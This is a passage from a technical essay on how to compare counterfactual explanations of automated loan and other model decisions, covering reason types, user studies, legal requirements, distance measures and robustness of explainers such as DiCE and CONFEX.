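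If only the direction has to match, Ana's and Ben's counterfactuals are similar enough. The bank could reasonably advise both to add two dollars of savings for every dollar of income until they reach a score of 100. But direction leaves out the size of the gap, which matters to someone who wants to contest the refusal. An applicant who scores 99 has the same direction but needs only $200 more income and $400 more savings. A misread payslip could account for a gap like that, but probably not for Ana's. Direction also has no clear meaning for a categorical feature, such as whether a job is temporary or permanent.

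Someone contesting a decision will often care most about which features changed. One of Alice's two counterfactuals changes her income and experience, and the other changes her sex. Asher and colleagues use a similar pair to argue that a true counterfactual about income can hide an unfair bias, and that an adequate explanation has to expose it. But a list of changed features isn't enough to show whom the bias is against. Suppose that changing only the applicant's sex turns a refused woman into an approved man in one counterfactual, and a refused man into an approved woman in another. The first is evidence of bias against women, and the second of bias against men.

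Exact matching of changed features can also be too strict, because explainers vary in how many features they change. Ignatiev and colleagues ran three explainers on the same tree-based models. On average, DiCE changed 2.3 features, Growing Spheres changed 3.5, and the method of Wachter and colleagues changed 20.6. Some of those 20 changes are presumably tiny. A comparison could ignore changes below a minimum size, but someone would have to choose that minimum for each feature.

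The most lenient option is to require that both endpoints satisfy the same rule. Some explainers return a range for each feature and guarantee that the model approves every combination within the ranges, so the recipient doesn't have to hit exact values. Whether two counterfactuals share such a region depends heavily on its shape. Any set of ranges that covers both Ana's and Ben's endpoints also covers an income of 54.4 with savings of 22, which scores 98.4, below the 100 needed for approval. No guaranteed region of this kind can therefore contain both endpoints, even though the two letters are nearly identical. The rule "income plus twice savings is at least 100" covers both, but it also covers every other case the original bank approves, including an income of 100 with no savings. Requiring both endpoints to satisfy this rule is therefore no stricter than requiring both counterfactuals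 to be valid.

Rules are more useful for auditing a model with several routes to approval. At the bank with two routes, Ana's closest counterfactual meets the scoring rule and Cleo's meets the income rule. An auditor would want to record those as separate findings.

### Same feature, different statement

Two counterfactuals can name the same feature and still say different things about the model. Amgoud and Cooper show how this happens by distinguishing five types of counterfactual. Their example is the model that decides where to take a friend:

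| | Friend likes climbing | Friend likes reading | Friend likes skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

A necessary reason has the form "if this had not been so, the decision would have been different". A sufficient reason has the form "if this had been so, the decision would have been different". Either kind can be global, meaning that it explains a decision wherever the model makes it, or local, meaning that it explains one case. A sceptical reason guarantees a different decision over a whole range of cases, while a credulous one needs only a single example. This gives five types:

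- A global necessary reason consists of values shared by every case with the decision. "Hot" is one for the beach. The mountain and the cinema have none.
- A sceptical necessary reason consists of values in one case. Replacing all of them, with any alternatives, changes the decision as long as everything else stays the same. For a climber on a mild day, "mild" and "climbing" are both reasons of this type.
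- A global sufficient reason consists of values that never occur together in a case with the decision. "Hot" and "reading" each rule out the mountain.
- A sceptical sufficient reason is a global sufficient reason made up entirely of values that the case doesn't already have.
- A credulous sufficient reason consists of the values that would turn the case into some other case with a different decision.

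On a mild day, the model sends the climber to the mountain. "If it had been hot" and "if it had been freezing" are both correct counterfactuals that change only the temperature. But hot weather rules out the mountain for everyone, so "hot" is a sceptical reason. Freezing weather rules it out for climbers and readers but not for skiers, so "freezing" is only a credulous reason. The model sends only one other case to the mountain, a skier on a freezing day. "If it had been hot" also explains the skier's case, but "if it had been freezing" doesn't, because the skier's day is already freezing.

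Necessary and sufficient reasons can differ in the same way. Suppose the model picks the cinema for a reader on a freezing day. The decision would have been different if the day had been hot. But it would not always have been different if the day hadn't been freezing, because the model also picks the cinema on mild days, so this case has no necessary reason.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that all explainers that look for the closest alternative produce credulous sufficient reasons. An ordinary counterfactual therefore guarantees only that one particular altered case gets a different decision. They suggest that necessary reasons suit people better, because people prefer short explanations and necessary reasons tend to be fewer and more compact. They base this on earlier psychological research and didn't test it on people. For a climber on a hot day, there is one global necessary reason and eight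 global sufficient ones. A drawback of necessary reasons as advice is that they identify what to move away from but don't provide a specific target.

The same distinction applies to Ana's original bank. "With savings of 25" gets Ana approved, but only because her income is 50. Ben, whose income is 48, would score 98 with the same savings and be refused. "With savings of 50" is enough at any income. The bank could send the second letter to everyone it refuses for a low score, but Ana would then think she needed $40,000 more in savings, when $15,000 would be enough.

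Ignatiev and colleagues propose a type of explanation that lies between these extremes, because it also states what has to stay the same. It has three parts: a set of changed features γ, new values for them, and a support δ, which is a set of other features that must keep their current values. The three parts must satisfy the condition that

the decision at x′ differs from the decision at x, for every x′ with the new values on γ and x's values on δ

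Features outside γ and δ can take any values. Suppose a model approves applicants who have either C or both A and B, and it has refused someone who has only A. Getting B would reverse the decision as long as the applicant keeps A, whether or not they have C. Getting C would reverse it regardless of A and B. Each explanation changes a single feature, but the first has A as its support and the second needs no support.

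A set of changed features can't provide this guarantee on its own. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the smallest sets that qualify as γ are exactly the smallest sets for which some change of values reverses the decision. The new values and the support extend the guarantee beyond one endpoint.

This gives a strict but reliable test for reuse. A second person with the same current values on the support can adopt the new values and also get the different decision. Ana's explanation would be "savings of 25, with income staying at 50". Ben fails the test because his income is 48.

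The test may be hard to pass in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues used 21 datasets with an average of about 27 features. For tree-based models, their explanations changed an average of 2.0 features and held 8.2 others fixed. For small neural networks, they changed 2.1 and held 20.6 fixed. So with the neural networks, two people would typically have to match on around 20 features that they aren't advised to change. Computing an explanation took an average of 2.1 seconds for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks, though larger models would probably take longer.

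### What studies with people show

Experiments with people give some indication of which differences matter in practice. The studies below compared how people performed with different explanations or how they rated them, but none asked participants whether two counterfactuals were the same.

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked participants to advise fictional students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a simple model used these ratings to accept or reject them. Participants could pick up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters, and each course added one star. They had to get the student accepted as soon as possible because the student was at risk of eviction.

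The model did not account for the timetable. The student could follow the counterfactual in two semesters with a convenient timetable but needed three with an inconvenient one, even though a different choice of courses would have taken two. The first experiment (100 participants) compared counterfactuals with reason codes, here a ranked list of the three most important skills. The third (102 participants) compared reason codes with a pair of counterfactuals.

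| | Accepted | Semesters needed, convenient timetable | Semesters needed, inconvenient timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Experiment 1: reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| Experiment 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Experiment 3: reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

The figures for semesters include only students who were accepted. In the second experiment, also with 100 participants, feature attributions did no better than reason codes.

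Most participants followed the counterfactual closely even when it was slow, so the choice of counterfactual matters a good deal. The third experiment also had a mixed timetable, in which one counterfactual took two semesters and the other took three. Participants given both needed 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for those given reason codes, and several said they chose the faster option. Both counterfactuals would have got the student accepted, but they weren't interchangeable for a student about to lose their home. No comparison based on the model's four features could have detected this difference. The experiment can't show how often such conflicts arise in real life, because Upadhyay and colleagues designed the timetables to create them.

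Counterfactuals can also differ in how much they teach people about a model. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), people played a game in which they fed a pack of aliens a mixture of five plants and tried to make the pack grow. A decision tree determined the growth. After every second round of feeding, players saw a counterfactual showing what would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw a plausible one, which had to come from the model's training data.

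Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more. They recruited 100 people and, after quality checks, analysed the results of 74, with 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group did better, with significantly larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds, but the difference averaged over the whole game wasn't significant. The plausible counterfactuals may have been harder to learn from because they were further from what players had just tried. Players had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so plausibility may well matter more in a familiar setting such as lending.

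The two groups performed differently but rated their explanations as about equally helpful and usable. Similarly, 74% of participants in Upadhyay and colleagues' first experiment preferred counterfactuals to reason codes, even though counterfactuals led to slower plans when the timetable was inconvenient. A provider therefore shouldn't rely on how much recipients like two explanations to judge whether they are interchangeable.

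In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed 252 people explanations for rejected loan applications. The explanations gave either single values ("an income of $854") or ranges ("an income between $412 and $1,013"). Each participant saw them as numbers in a table, as sentences or as a diagram, then answered 12 questions about which changes would get an application approved, what the model would decide about a new application, and which feature was closest to causing a rejection.

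People given ranges scored 9.24 out of 12 on average, and people given points scored 5.46. Some advantage is unsurprising because ranges contain more information, but this one is large. VanNostrand and colleagues found that the choice between tables, sentences and diagrams had no significant effect on understanding. These results suggest that two letters can differ in format without much harm, but that a point is a poor replacement for a range, even a range that contains it.

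The written answers come closest to showing how people judge similarity for themselves. Of the 125 participants who saw points, 45 said they relied on closeness, assuming that an application near or similar to the counterfactual was more likely to be approved. That assumption can easily be wrong. For example, an application at (55, 22) is only 1 away from Ana's endpoint, but it scores 99 and the bank refuses it.

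Two other studies suggest that distance leaves out things that matter to recipients. *Features of Explainability* (2022) tested 127 people on explanations of an automated drink-driving assessment, which used categorical features such as gender and continuous ones such as body weight. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, people understood the system better when the counterfactuals used categorical features. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) found that people rated explanations with explicit steps as more actionable than counterfactuals. So "raise your savings to $25,000" may not be interchangeable, as advice, with a monthly plan for reaching that amount.

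### Similar explanations for similar people

Fairness is another reason to compare explanations across people. Cleo might reasonably ask why the bank with two routes tells her to get a large raise but tells Ana, whose finances are similar, to save a lot more. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) treats similar explanations for similar inputs as a key requirement.

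Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, gives several reasons for wanting explanations to be stable. Data always contain some measurement error, and a small error shouldn't completely change the explanation. Similar things in the world also usually have similar explanations, so an explanation that varies greatly between similar cases probably doesn't reflect a real pattern. Finally, if several explanations are equally good, a provider who presents just one as correct gives the recipient a misleading impression of objectivity. Hancox-Li warns that unstable explanations can even be a moral hazard in some contexts. For example, a bank that can choose between several valid counterfactuals could pick the least embarrassing one.

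Hancox-Li's argument is strongest when people use a model to learn about the world. In one example, researchers compared many equally accurate models of reoffending and found that those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. An explanation of any one of these models would be weak evidence about what actually predicts reoffending. But Hancox-Li accepts that real patterns may not matter if the aim is only to tell affected people how a particular model processed their data. Ana's letter has roughly that aim, so this part of the argument gives her bank only limited reason to make similar applicants' letters match.

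The fairness argument has other limits. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for some models, explanations can't both vary smoothly between similar people and give useful advice to everyone who could act on it. People with similar data may also differ in ways the data doesn't record. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of someone who can't work extra shifts because of childcare and might do better to use less of their credit limit.

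Most importantly, explanations can be consistent but unfair. Bob could tell every woman he refuses that she needs a higher income, without mentioning that she would have got the loan if she were a man. Similar women would get similar explanations, and none of them would learn about the discrimination.

It seems more defensible to ask that similar people get equally useful explanations. The bank could do this for Ana and Cleo by telling both about both routes, so that each could choose the one that suits her. Upadhyay and colleagues' third experiment gives this some support, since acceptance was highest when participants saw two counterfactuals.

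### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals or require the explanation to be unique to the person, so a bank could presumably send Ana and Ben the same text if it were accurate for both. A counterfactual alone would probably not be enough, because it doesn't describe the system's role.

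The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to requiring a counterfactual. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered what a company must tell someone about an automated credit assessment. The court indicated that it could be enough to explain to what extent a variation in the person's data would have changed the result. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues had proposed that organisations go further and give counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not they were fully automated.

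In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can request these. The official commentary says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reason codes in Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments are a version of this notice.

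A notice like this is essentially a list of features, so two applicants can receive identical notices even if they need very different changes. The commentary also describes ways to choose the features that look more like feature attribution than a search for counterfactuals, such as picking the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. At Ana's bank, these shortfalls match the SHAP attributions, which put savings ahead of income for both Ana and Ben. Cleo falls short by 8 points on income and 22 on savings, so all three would get the same notice, with savings first and income second. These notices are interchangeable as statements of reasons, but as advice the notice would mislead Cleo, because it puts savings first and her closest route to approval is a raise.

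## Measuring the distance between counterfactuals

Two counterfactuals with numerical features rarely match exactly, so comparing them requires a distance measure and a tolerance. The measure has to come first, and the choice of measure alone can determine whether two counterfactuals count as similar, because two reasonable measures may rank the same counterfactuals in opposite orders. Setting a sensible tolerance then requires testing how well a reused counterfactual works for its new recipient.

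### Distances between endpoints

Euclidean distance takes the numbers as the bank happens to record them. For two endpoints a and b, with k running over the features, it is

√( Σₖ (aₖ − bₖ)² )

Suppose the bank wants a replacement for Ana's endpoint, (56, 22), and has two candidates. One is her savings-only option, (50, 25). The other, (56, 27), requires the same raise as (56, 22) and $5,000 more in savings. Their distances from (56, 22) are 6.7 and 5, so the second is closer. If the bank recorded monthly instead of annual income, the income difference of 6 would shrink to 0.5. The distances would then be 3.0 and 5, and the first candidate would be closer, although the advice in the letters would be the same.

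The scaled Manhattan distance that Wachter and colleagues proposed for measuring how far a counterfactual is from the original input avoids this problem. It divides the difference in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), and a change of units multiplies both by the same factor. If the MAD is 10 for both features, the candidates are 0.9 and 0.5 away, and these distances stay the same if the bank records income in a different unit. The scaling fails if more than half of all applicants have no savings, because the MAD of savings is then zero and the formula divides by zero.

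Both measures treat features separately, so they miss how features vary together. Mahalanobis distance includes this through the covariance matrix V, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair is correlated:

√( (a − b)ᵀ V⁻¹ (a − b) )

Suppose income and savings both have a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.6. The endpoints (50, 25) and (62, 25) are equally far from (56, 22) by the first two measures, but their Mahalanobis distances from it are 0.68 and 0.40. The endpoint (62, 25) is closer because people who earn more also tend to save more, and the step to it raises both income and savings. Mahalanobis distance is useful for judging whether a difference is unusual, but it has little to do with whether Ana would find that difference hard to achieve. It also has no natural way to handle categories.

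Gower distance does handle them. It gives every feature a score between 0 and 1 and takes the average:

(1/d) Σₖ gₖ

Here d is the number of features. For a numerical feature, gₖ is |aₖ − bₖ| divided by the range of that feature in the data. For a categorical feature, gₖ is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. A mismatch between a temporary and a permanent job therefore counts as much as the gap between the lowest and highest incomes in the data. The range is also sensitive to outliers. If savings run from 0 to 100 and an applicant with 1,000 is added, every other difference in savings counts for a tenth of what it did.

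The average can also hide an important difference. With 20 features, a mismatch on sex adds only 0.05 to the Gower distance, so an endpoint that changes Alice's sex could look nearly the same as one that doesn't. Someone looking for discrimination should compare protected features separately.

None of these distances depends on the model, so two endpoints can be very close by all four measures even if the model approves one and refuses the other.

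### Distances between changes

The changes u = a − x₁ and v = b − x₂ can be compared by the length of their difference, ‖u − v‖, or by direction alone, using cosine distance:

1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is 0 for parallel changes, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. For the sets of changed features, F₁ and F₂, the usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

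|F₁ ∩ F₂| / |F₁ ∪ F₂|

If two counterfactuals are for the same person, the input cancels, so ‖u − v‖ equals the distance between the endpoints. For two different people, these two distances can differ widely. The table below compares Ana's closest counterfactual with Ben's, with her own savings-only option, and with those of two other applicants, Dora and Eli. Dora starts at (56, 10), so her change to Ana's endpoint is (0, 12). Eli starts at (79, 10), which scores 99, so his closest change is only (0.2, 0.4). The Gower figures assume both features have a range of 100.

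| | Ana and Ben | Ana's two options | Ana and Dora | Ana and Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints, scaled Manhattan | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Endpoints, Euclidean | 1.8 | 6.7 | 0 | 25.9 |
| Endpoints, Mahalanobis | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Endpoints, Gower | 0.012 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Changes, Euclidean | 0.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| Changes, cosine distance | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Changed features, Jaccard overlap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

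Ana and Dora have the same counterfactual by any endpoint measure, and Ana and Eli have very different ones. Cosine distance and Jaccard overlap give the opposite result. The four endpoint measures agree here only because every endpoint in the table lies on the same straight boundary, so all the differences point along one line. The candidates (56, 27) and (62, 25) are off that line, which is why the measures could disagree about them.

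Cosine distance ignores the size of a change, so it doesn't distinguish Eli's $200 raise from Ana's $6,000 raise. Although it measures an angle, it also depends on units. Ana's two options are 27 degrees apart when income is measured annually, but only 2.4 degrees apart when it is measured monthly.

Jaccard overlap also ignores how much a feature changes and whether it goes up or down. Artelt, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *Why Here and Not There?*, use a simpler measure, the number of features that both counterfactuals change, which is the numerator of the Jaccard formula. Without the denominator, counterfactuals that change more features tend to score as more similar. Two counterfactuals that each change 20 features and share three of them get a count of 3 and a Jaccard overlap of 0.08, while two that change exactly the same two features get a count of 2 and a Jaccard overlap of 1.

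Combining measures may be safer than using any single one. *Fair Recourse for All* describes similar counterfactuals as ones that change the same or similar features by comparable amounts. Testing for this requires measuring both the overlap in changed features and the distance between the changes. Of the four pairs in the table, only Ana and Ben would clearly pass.

### Local instability

A provider may also want one number for how much an explainer's answers vary between similar people. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, define the local instability at an input x as the expected distance between its counterfactual c and the counterfactual c′ of a randomly altered copy x′:

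E[ dist(c, c′) ]

The alteration can be random noise, or it can set some features to zero. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) reports that most studies of how counterfactuals respond to changes in the input use this measure.

Artelt and colleagues first prove a bound that holds for any model, as long as the explainer returns the closest endpoint. If x and x′ are at most ε apart, then

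‖c − c′‖ ≤ 2ε + 2‖x − c‖

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. The distance from c to c′ is at most the distance from c to x′ plus the distance from x′ to c′. The second term can't exceed the first, because c′ is the closest endpoint to x′, so the sum is at most twice the distance from c to x′. That distance is at most ε + ‖x − c‖, so the distance from c to c′ is at most 2(ε + ‖x − c‖).

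For Ana and Ben the bound is 30.8, but their endpoints are only 1.8 apart. Artelt and colleagues call the bound rather loose. But it is nearly reached in the earlier example of a model that rejects values between 0 and 10, where the inputs 4.9 and 5.1 give a bound of 10.2 and their endpoints are 10 apart. So nobody can tighten the bound much without assuming something about the model.

For linear classifiers, they work out the instability exactly. Suppose the model decides by the sign of wᵀx, where w has length 1. (Ana's bank fits this description after a shift and a rescaling of the score.) The closest endpoint removes the part of x that points along w:

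c = x − (wᵀx)w

Now add noise δ to the input. The new endpoint is c′ = x + δ − (wᵀx + wᵀδ)w, and subtracting c leaves

c′ − c = δ − (wᵀδ)w

The endpoint moves by the noise minus the part of the noise that points towards or away from the boundary. By Pythagoras, the squared distance it moves is ‖δ‖² − (wᵀδ)². If the noise is Gaussian and independent across features, with covariance matrix V, the expected value is

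trace(V) − wᵀVw

If each of the d features has a variance of 1, the first term is d and the second is 1, so the expected squared distance is d − 1. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a variance of ε²/3, so the expected squared distance becomes ε²(d − 1)/3.

The instability therefore grows with the number of features, which Artelt and colleagues describe as a curse of dimensionality. With 101 features, the two counterfactuals are typically about 10 apart. But the inputs are also about 10 apart, because each feature adds its own noise, so the explainer isn't amplifying the difference between them.

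The changes, by contrast, are −(wᵀx)w before the noise and −(wᵀx + wᵀδ)w after it. Both are multiples of w, so they stay parallel, and they point the same way unless the noise carries the input across the boundary. The expected squared difference between them is 1, however many features there are. The squared distance between two inputs equals the squared distance between their endpoints plus the squared distance between their changes. For Ana and Ben, this gives 4 = 3.2 + 0.8.

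The same explainer can therefore look unstable or very stable, depending on whether the provider measures the distance between endpoints or between changes. If the counterfactuals serve as advice, the distance between changes seems more relevant, since most of the distance between endpoints comes from differences the two people already had. But the distance between changes doesn't measure validity, since Ana's change is exactly parallel to Ben's and would still leave Ben two points short.

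### Closest and plausible counterfactuals

Artelt and colleagues also tested whether plausible counterfactuals are more stable than closest ones. Their search for plausible counterfactuals also requires the endpoint to lie where the estimated density of the data is above a threshold. They used three standard datasets, on wine, breast cancer and handwritten digits, and three kinds of model: softmax regression, decision trees and GLVQ, which classifies a case by its nearest prototype. For each test case that the model classified correctly, they computed counterfactuals before and after adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The table gives the median Manhattan distance between the two.

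| | Softmax regression | Decision tree | GLVQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, closest | 10.16 | 9.25 | 9.95 |
| Wine, plausible | 1.87 | 2.42 | 1.74 |
| Breast cancer, closest | 24.04 | 24.05 | 23.34 |
| Breast cancer, plausible | 22.48 | 23.11 | 21.42 |
| Digits, closest | 53.71 | 56.56 | 57.66 |
| Digits, plausible | 48.78 | 49.40 | 49.46 |

Plausible counterfactuals were more stable in all nine comparisons. The benefit was around 80% for wine, 9 to 14% for digits and 4 to 8% for breast cancer. Plausible counterfactuals were also more stable when Artelt and colleagues masked up to half of the features instead of adding noise.

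A likely reason is that the density condition pulls different people's endpoints towards the same well-populated areas. This makes the endpoints more similar but probably also harder to reach, and the experiment didn't measure how much harder. An explainer that gave every refused applicant the same endpoint, even an income of ten million dollars, would have a local instability of zero.

### Dividing by the cost

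*CONFEX* relates the distance between two endpoints to the cost of the first:

sensitivity = E[ ‖c′ − c‖ / ‖c − x‖ ]

Dividing removes the overall scale, which makes it easier for a provider to compare datasets. It also makes the same gap count for more when someone was closer to approval. Comparing Ana with Ben gives 1.8/13.4, or 0.13. Eli's counterfactual is only 0.45 from his starting point, so when he is compared with someone who earns $2,000 less, their endpoints are also 1.8 apart but the ratio is 4. The measure isn't symmetric, since starting from Ben instead of Ana gives 0.125.

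The CONFEX explainer accepts an endpoint only if the model is certain enough about it. Its main version, CONFEX-Tree, estimates this certainty separately in small regions of the data. Its developers compared it with other explainers, including one that returns the exact closest endpoint. They drew altered inputs at random from a ball around the original whose volume was 0.1% of the feature space. These are some of the results for a neural network trained on California housing data. Plausibility runs from −1 for an outlier to 1 for an ordinary case.

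| Explainer | Cost | Plausibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact closest endpoint | 0.02 | 0.38 | 4.18 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| ECCCo, which also penalises uncertainty | 0.35 | −0.61 | 0.02 |
| Greedy search for a confident prediction | 1.71 | −0.98 | 0.01 |

Ranking the explainers by sensitivity reverses their ranking by cost. The same was true with a random forest in place of the neural network and a partly different set of explainers. The greedy search had the best sensitivity in the table, but its counterfactuals resembled almost nothing in the data. One setting of CONFEX-Tree was more extreme, with a sensitivity of 0.00 and the lowest possible plausibility.

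The size of the ball explains much of this. With eight features scaled from 0 to 1, a ball of that volume has a radius of about 0.35, so a typical altered input was about 0.3 from the original. The exact closest endpoint was on average only 0.02 away. The "small" alterations were therefore more than ten times as large as the recommended change, so a high ratio was almost guaranteed.

Higher cost doesn't always bring lower sensitivity. For a random forest on German credit data, CONFEX-Tree had both a higher cost than the exact method (2.58 against 1.69) and a higher sensitivity (0.028 against 0.009). But a low sensitivity figure is hard to interpret without knowing the cost and the size of the alterations.

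It's also unclear whether recipients would agree with any of these numbers. Jiang and colleagues found no user experiments on robustness among the studies they surveyed.

### Comparing sets of counterfactuals

Many explainers return several counterfactuals, so a provider may need to compare Ana's whole list with Ben's. Leofante and Potyka match each counterfactual with the nearest one in the other list. For lists S₁ and S₂, their average set distance is

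½ · mean over c₁ in S₁ of [ min over c₂ in S₂ of dist(c₁, c₂) ] + ½ · mean over c₂ in S₂ of [ min over c₁ in S₁ of dist(c₂, c₁) ]

The maximum set distance replaces both means with maxima. If each list has only one entry, both formulas give the ordinary distance between the two counterfactuals.

Suppose the bank that also approves any income of at least 65 gives Ana three options: (56, 22), (50, 25) and (65, 10). It gives Ben two: (54.4, 22.8) and his savings-only option, (48, 26). Ana's first two options are 1.8 and 2.2 from the nearest options in Ben's list, but her third is 16.6 from the nearest. Both of Ben's options have a match in Ana's list, at distances of 1.8 and 2.2.

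- The average set distance is ½ × 6.9 + ½ × 2.0 = 4.4.
- The maximum set distance is ½ × 16.6 + ½ × 2.2 = 9.4.

If the bank also tells Ben about the income route, the average falls to 1.3 and the maximum to 2.2. The maximum is better at revealing that one person has lost an option, but it averages the two directions, so a gap in one direction counts for only half. The more familiar Hausdorff distance takes the larger of the two directions and would be 16.6 before the bank adds Ben's third option.

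### Returning every near-optimal counterfactual

As the example of the ball showed, an explainer that returns only the closest endpoint cannot, in general, guarantee similar answers for similar inputs. Leofante and Potyka prove that returning a longer list of endpoints can provide part of that guarantee.

The stronger definition is the (ε, k)-robustness described earlier, with the maximum set distance between two lists in place of the distance between two endpoints. The weaker one, weak ε-robustness, requires only that if c is a closest counterfactual for one input, it also appears somewhere in the list for any other input that has the same decision and is less than ε away.

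An exhaustive explainer returns every endpoint whose cost is within a tolerance ε of the lowest possible cost. Leofante and Potyka show that such an explainer is weakly ε/2-robust, so it meets the weaker definition. Let cost*(x) be the lowest possible cost at x, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ are less than ε/2 apart and that c₁ is the closest endpoint to x₁.

1. The distance from x₂ to c₁ is less than ε/2 + cost*(x₁), by the triangle inequality.
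2. cost*(x₁) is less than cost*(x₂) + ε/2, because anyone at x₁ could go to x₂'s endpoint instead.
3. So c₁ costs the person at x₂ less than cost*(x₂) + ε, which puts it on their list.

For example, Ana's and Cleo's closest counterfactuals take different routes, one mainly through savings and the other through a raise. But Ana's endpoint is only 0.6 farther from Cleo's input than Cleo's own endpoint is, and Cleo's endpoint is 1.6 farther from Ana's input than Ana's own is. With a tolerance of 2, both women would see both routes. Because their inputs are 2.2 apart, the theorem guarantees this only for a tolerance above about 4.5, which is higher than this case requires.

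The exhaustive explainer doesn't meet the stronger definition. Suppose the bank's tolerance barely keeps the income-only option, (65, 10), on Ana's list. An applicant who earns $10 less would lose the whole income route, and the distance between the two lists would jump. Leofante and Potyka show that an endpoint is safer the further it is inside the tolerance. If its distance from the original input could increase by δ and it would still qualify, it stays on the list for every input that is less than δ/2 away and gets the same decision.

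A drawback is that the list is usually infinite with continuous features, and with discrete ones its length can grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Dropping the near-duplicates

Most entries on such a list are almost the same as others, so Leofante and Potyka propose a shorter list built from the training data.

1. Take all training examples that the model puts in a different class from the input, and sort them by distance from the input.
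2. Keep the nearest ones, either a fixed number or all those within a set percentage of the smallest distance, m.
3. Start a new list with the closest example. Go through the rest in order, adding an example only if it differs enough from everything already on the list.
4. For each example on the list, search along the straight line back to the input for the nearest point that the model still puts in the different class.

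The third step is a test of interchangeability, since it drops any counterfactual similar to one already in the set. Leofante and Potyka offer two versions. One requires a minimum angle between the changes, measured by cosine distance. The other requires the endpoints to be at least (1 + β)·m apart, where β is a number between 0 and 1.

The two versions can give different results. Suppose the candidates are Ana's three options at the two-route bank, and β is 0.5 in both versions. The list starts with (56, 22), her closest option at a distance of 13.4. The angle test drops the savings-only option, whose cosine distance from (56, 22) is 0.11, and keeps the income-only option, whose cosine distance is 0.55. The distance test drops both because it requires a gap of 1.5 × 13.4 = 20.1, and neither is that far away.

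Both versions therefore remove the only option Ana could use if she can't get a raise. A provider could reduce this risk by keeping any counterfactual that leaves unchanged a feature the others change, whatever the angle or distance.

Leofante and Potyka compared their method with DiCE, a widely used explainer that also returns several counterfactuals. They trained small neural networks on five datasets, limited both methods to five counterfactuals per input, and compared each method's list for an input with its list for a slightly altered copy. These are the averages for three of the datasets, using Euclidean distance and the angle test. Cost is the average distance from the input to its counterfactuals, and diversity is the average distance between those counterfactuals.

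| | Diabetes, new method | Diabetes, DiCE | Air pollution, new method | Air pollution, DiCE | News popularity, new method | News popularity, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum set distance | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Cost | 0.52 | 1.06 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| Diversity | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Time (seconds) | 0.02 | 75 | 0.02 | 129 | 0.30 | 340 |

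The new method was far faster than DiCE, and its counterfactuals were closer to the input. Its set distances were also smaller, although they varied widely from one input to the next. DiCE's lists were more diverse on two of the three datasets. Leofante and Potyka suspected that this was because their final step pulls all the counterfactuals back towards the input. When they left that step out, diversity on the diabetes data rose from 0.63 to 0.78 and distance from the input rose from 0.52 to 0.64.

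Which method is more stable also depends on the measure. DiCE's counterfactuals were about twice as far from the input, so they had more room to differ. Dividing the maximum set distances in the table by the costs, an approach similar to CONFEX's, gives 0.46 for the new method and 0.36 for DiCE on the diabetes data, 0.52 and 0.33 on air pollution, and 0.69 and 0.64 on news popularity. By this rough measure DiCE was more stable on all three, although it loses its lead on news popularity if the average set distance is used instead of the maximum. The undivided distance is still the right measure for someone who wants to know by how many dollars two applicants' letters will differ.

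### Diversity is similarity read backwards

DiCE needs a way to tell whether its counterfactuals are different enough. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, based it on determinantal point processes, a mathematical tool for choosing varied sets. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets out the quantity that DiCE minimises over k counterfactuals:

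(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, c_k)

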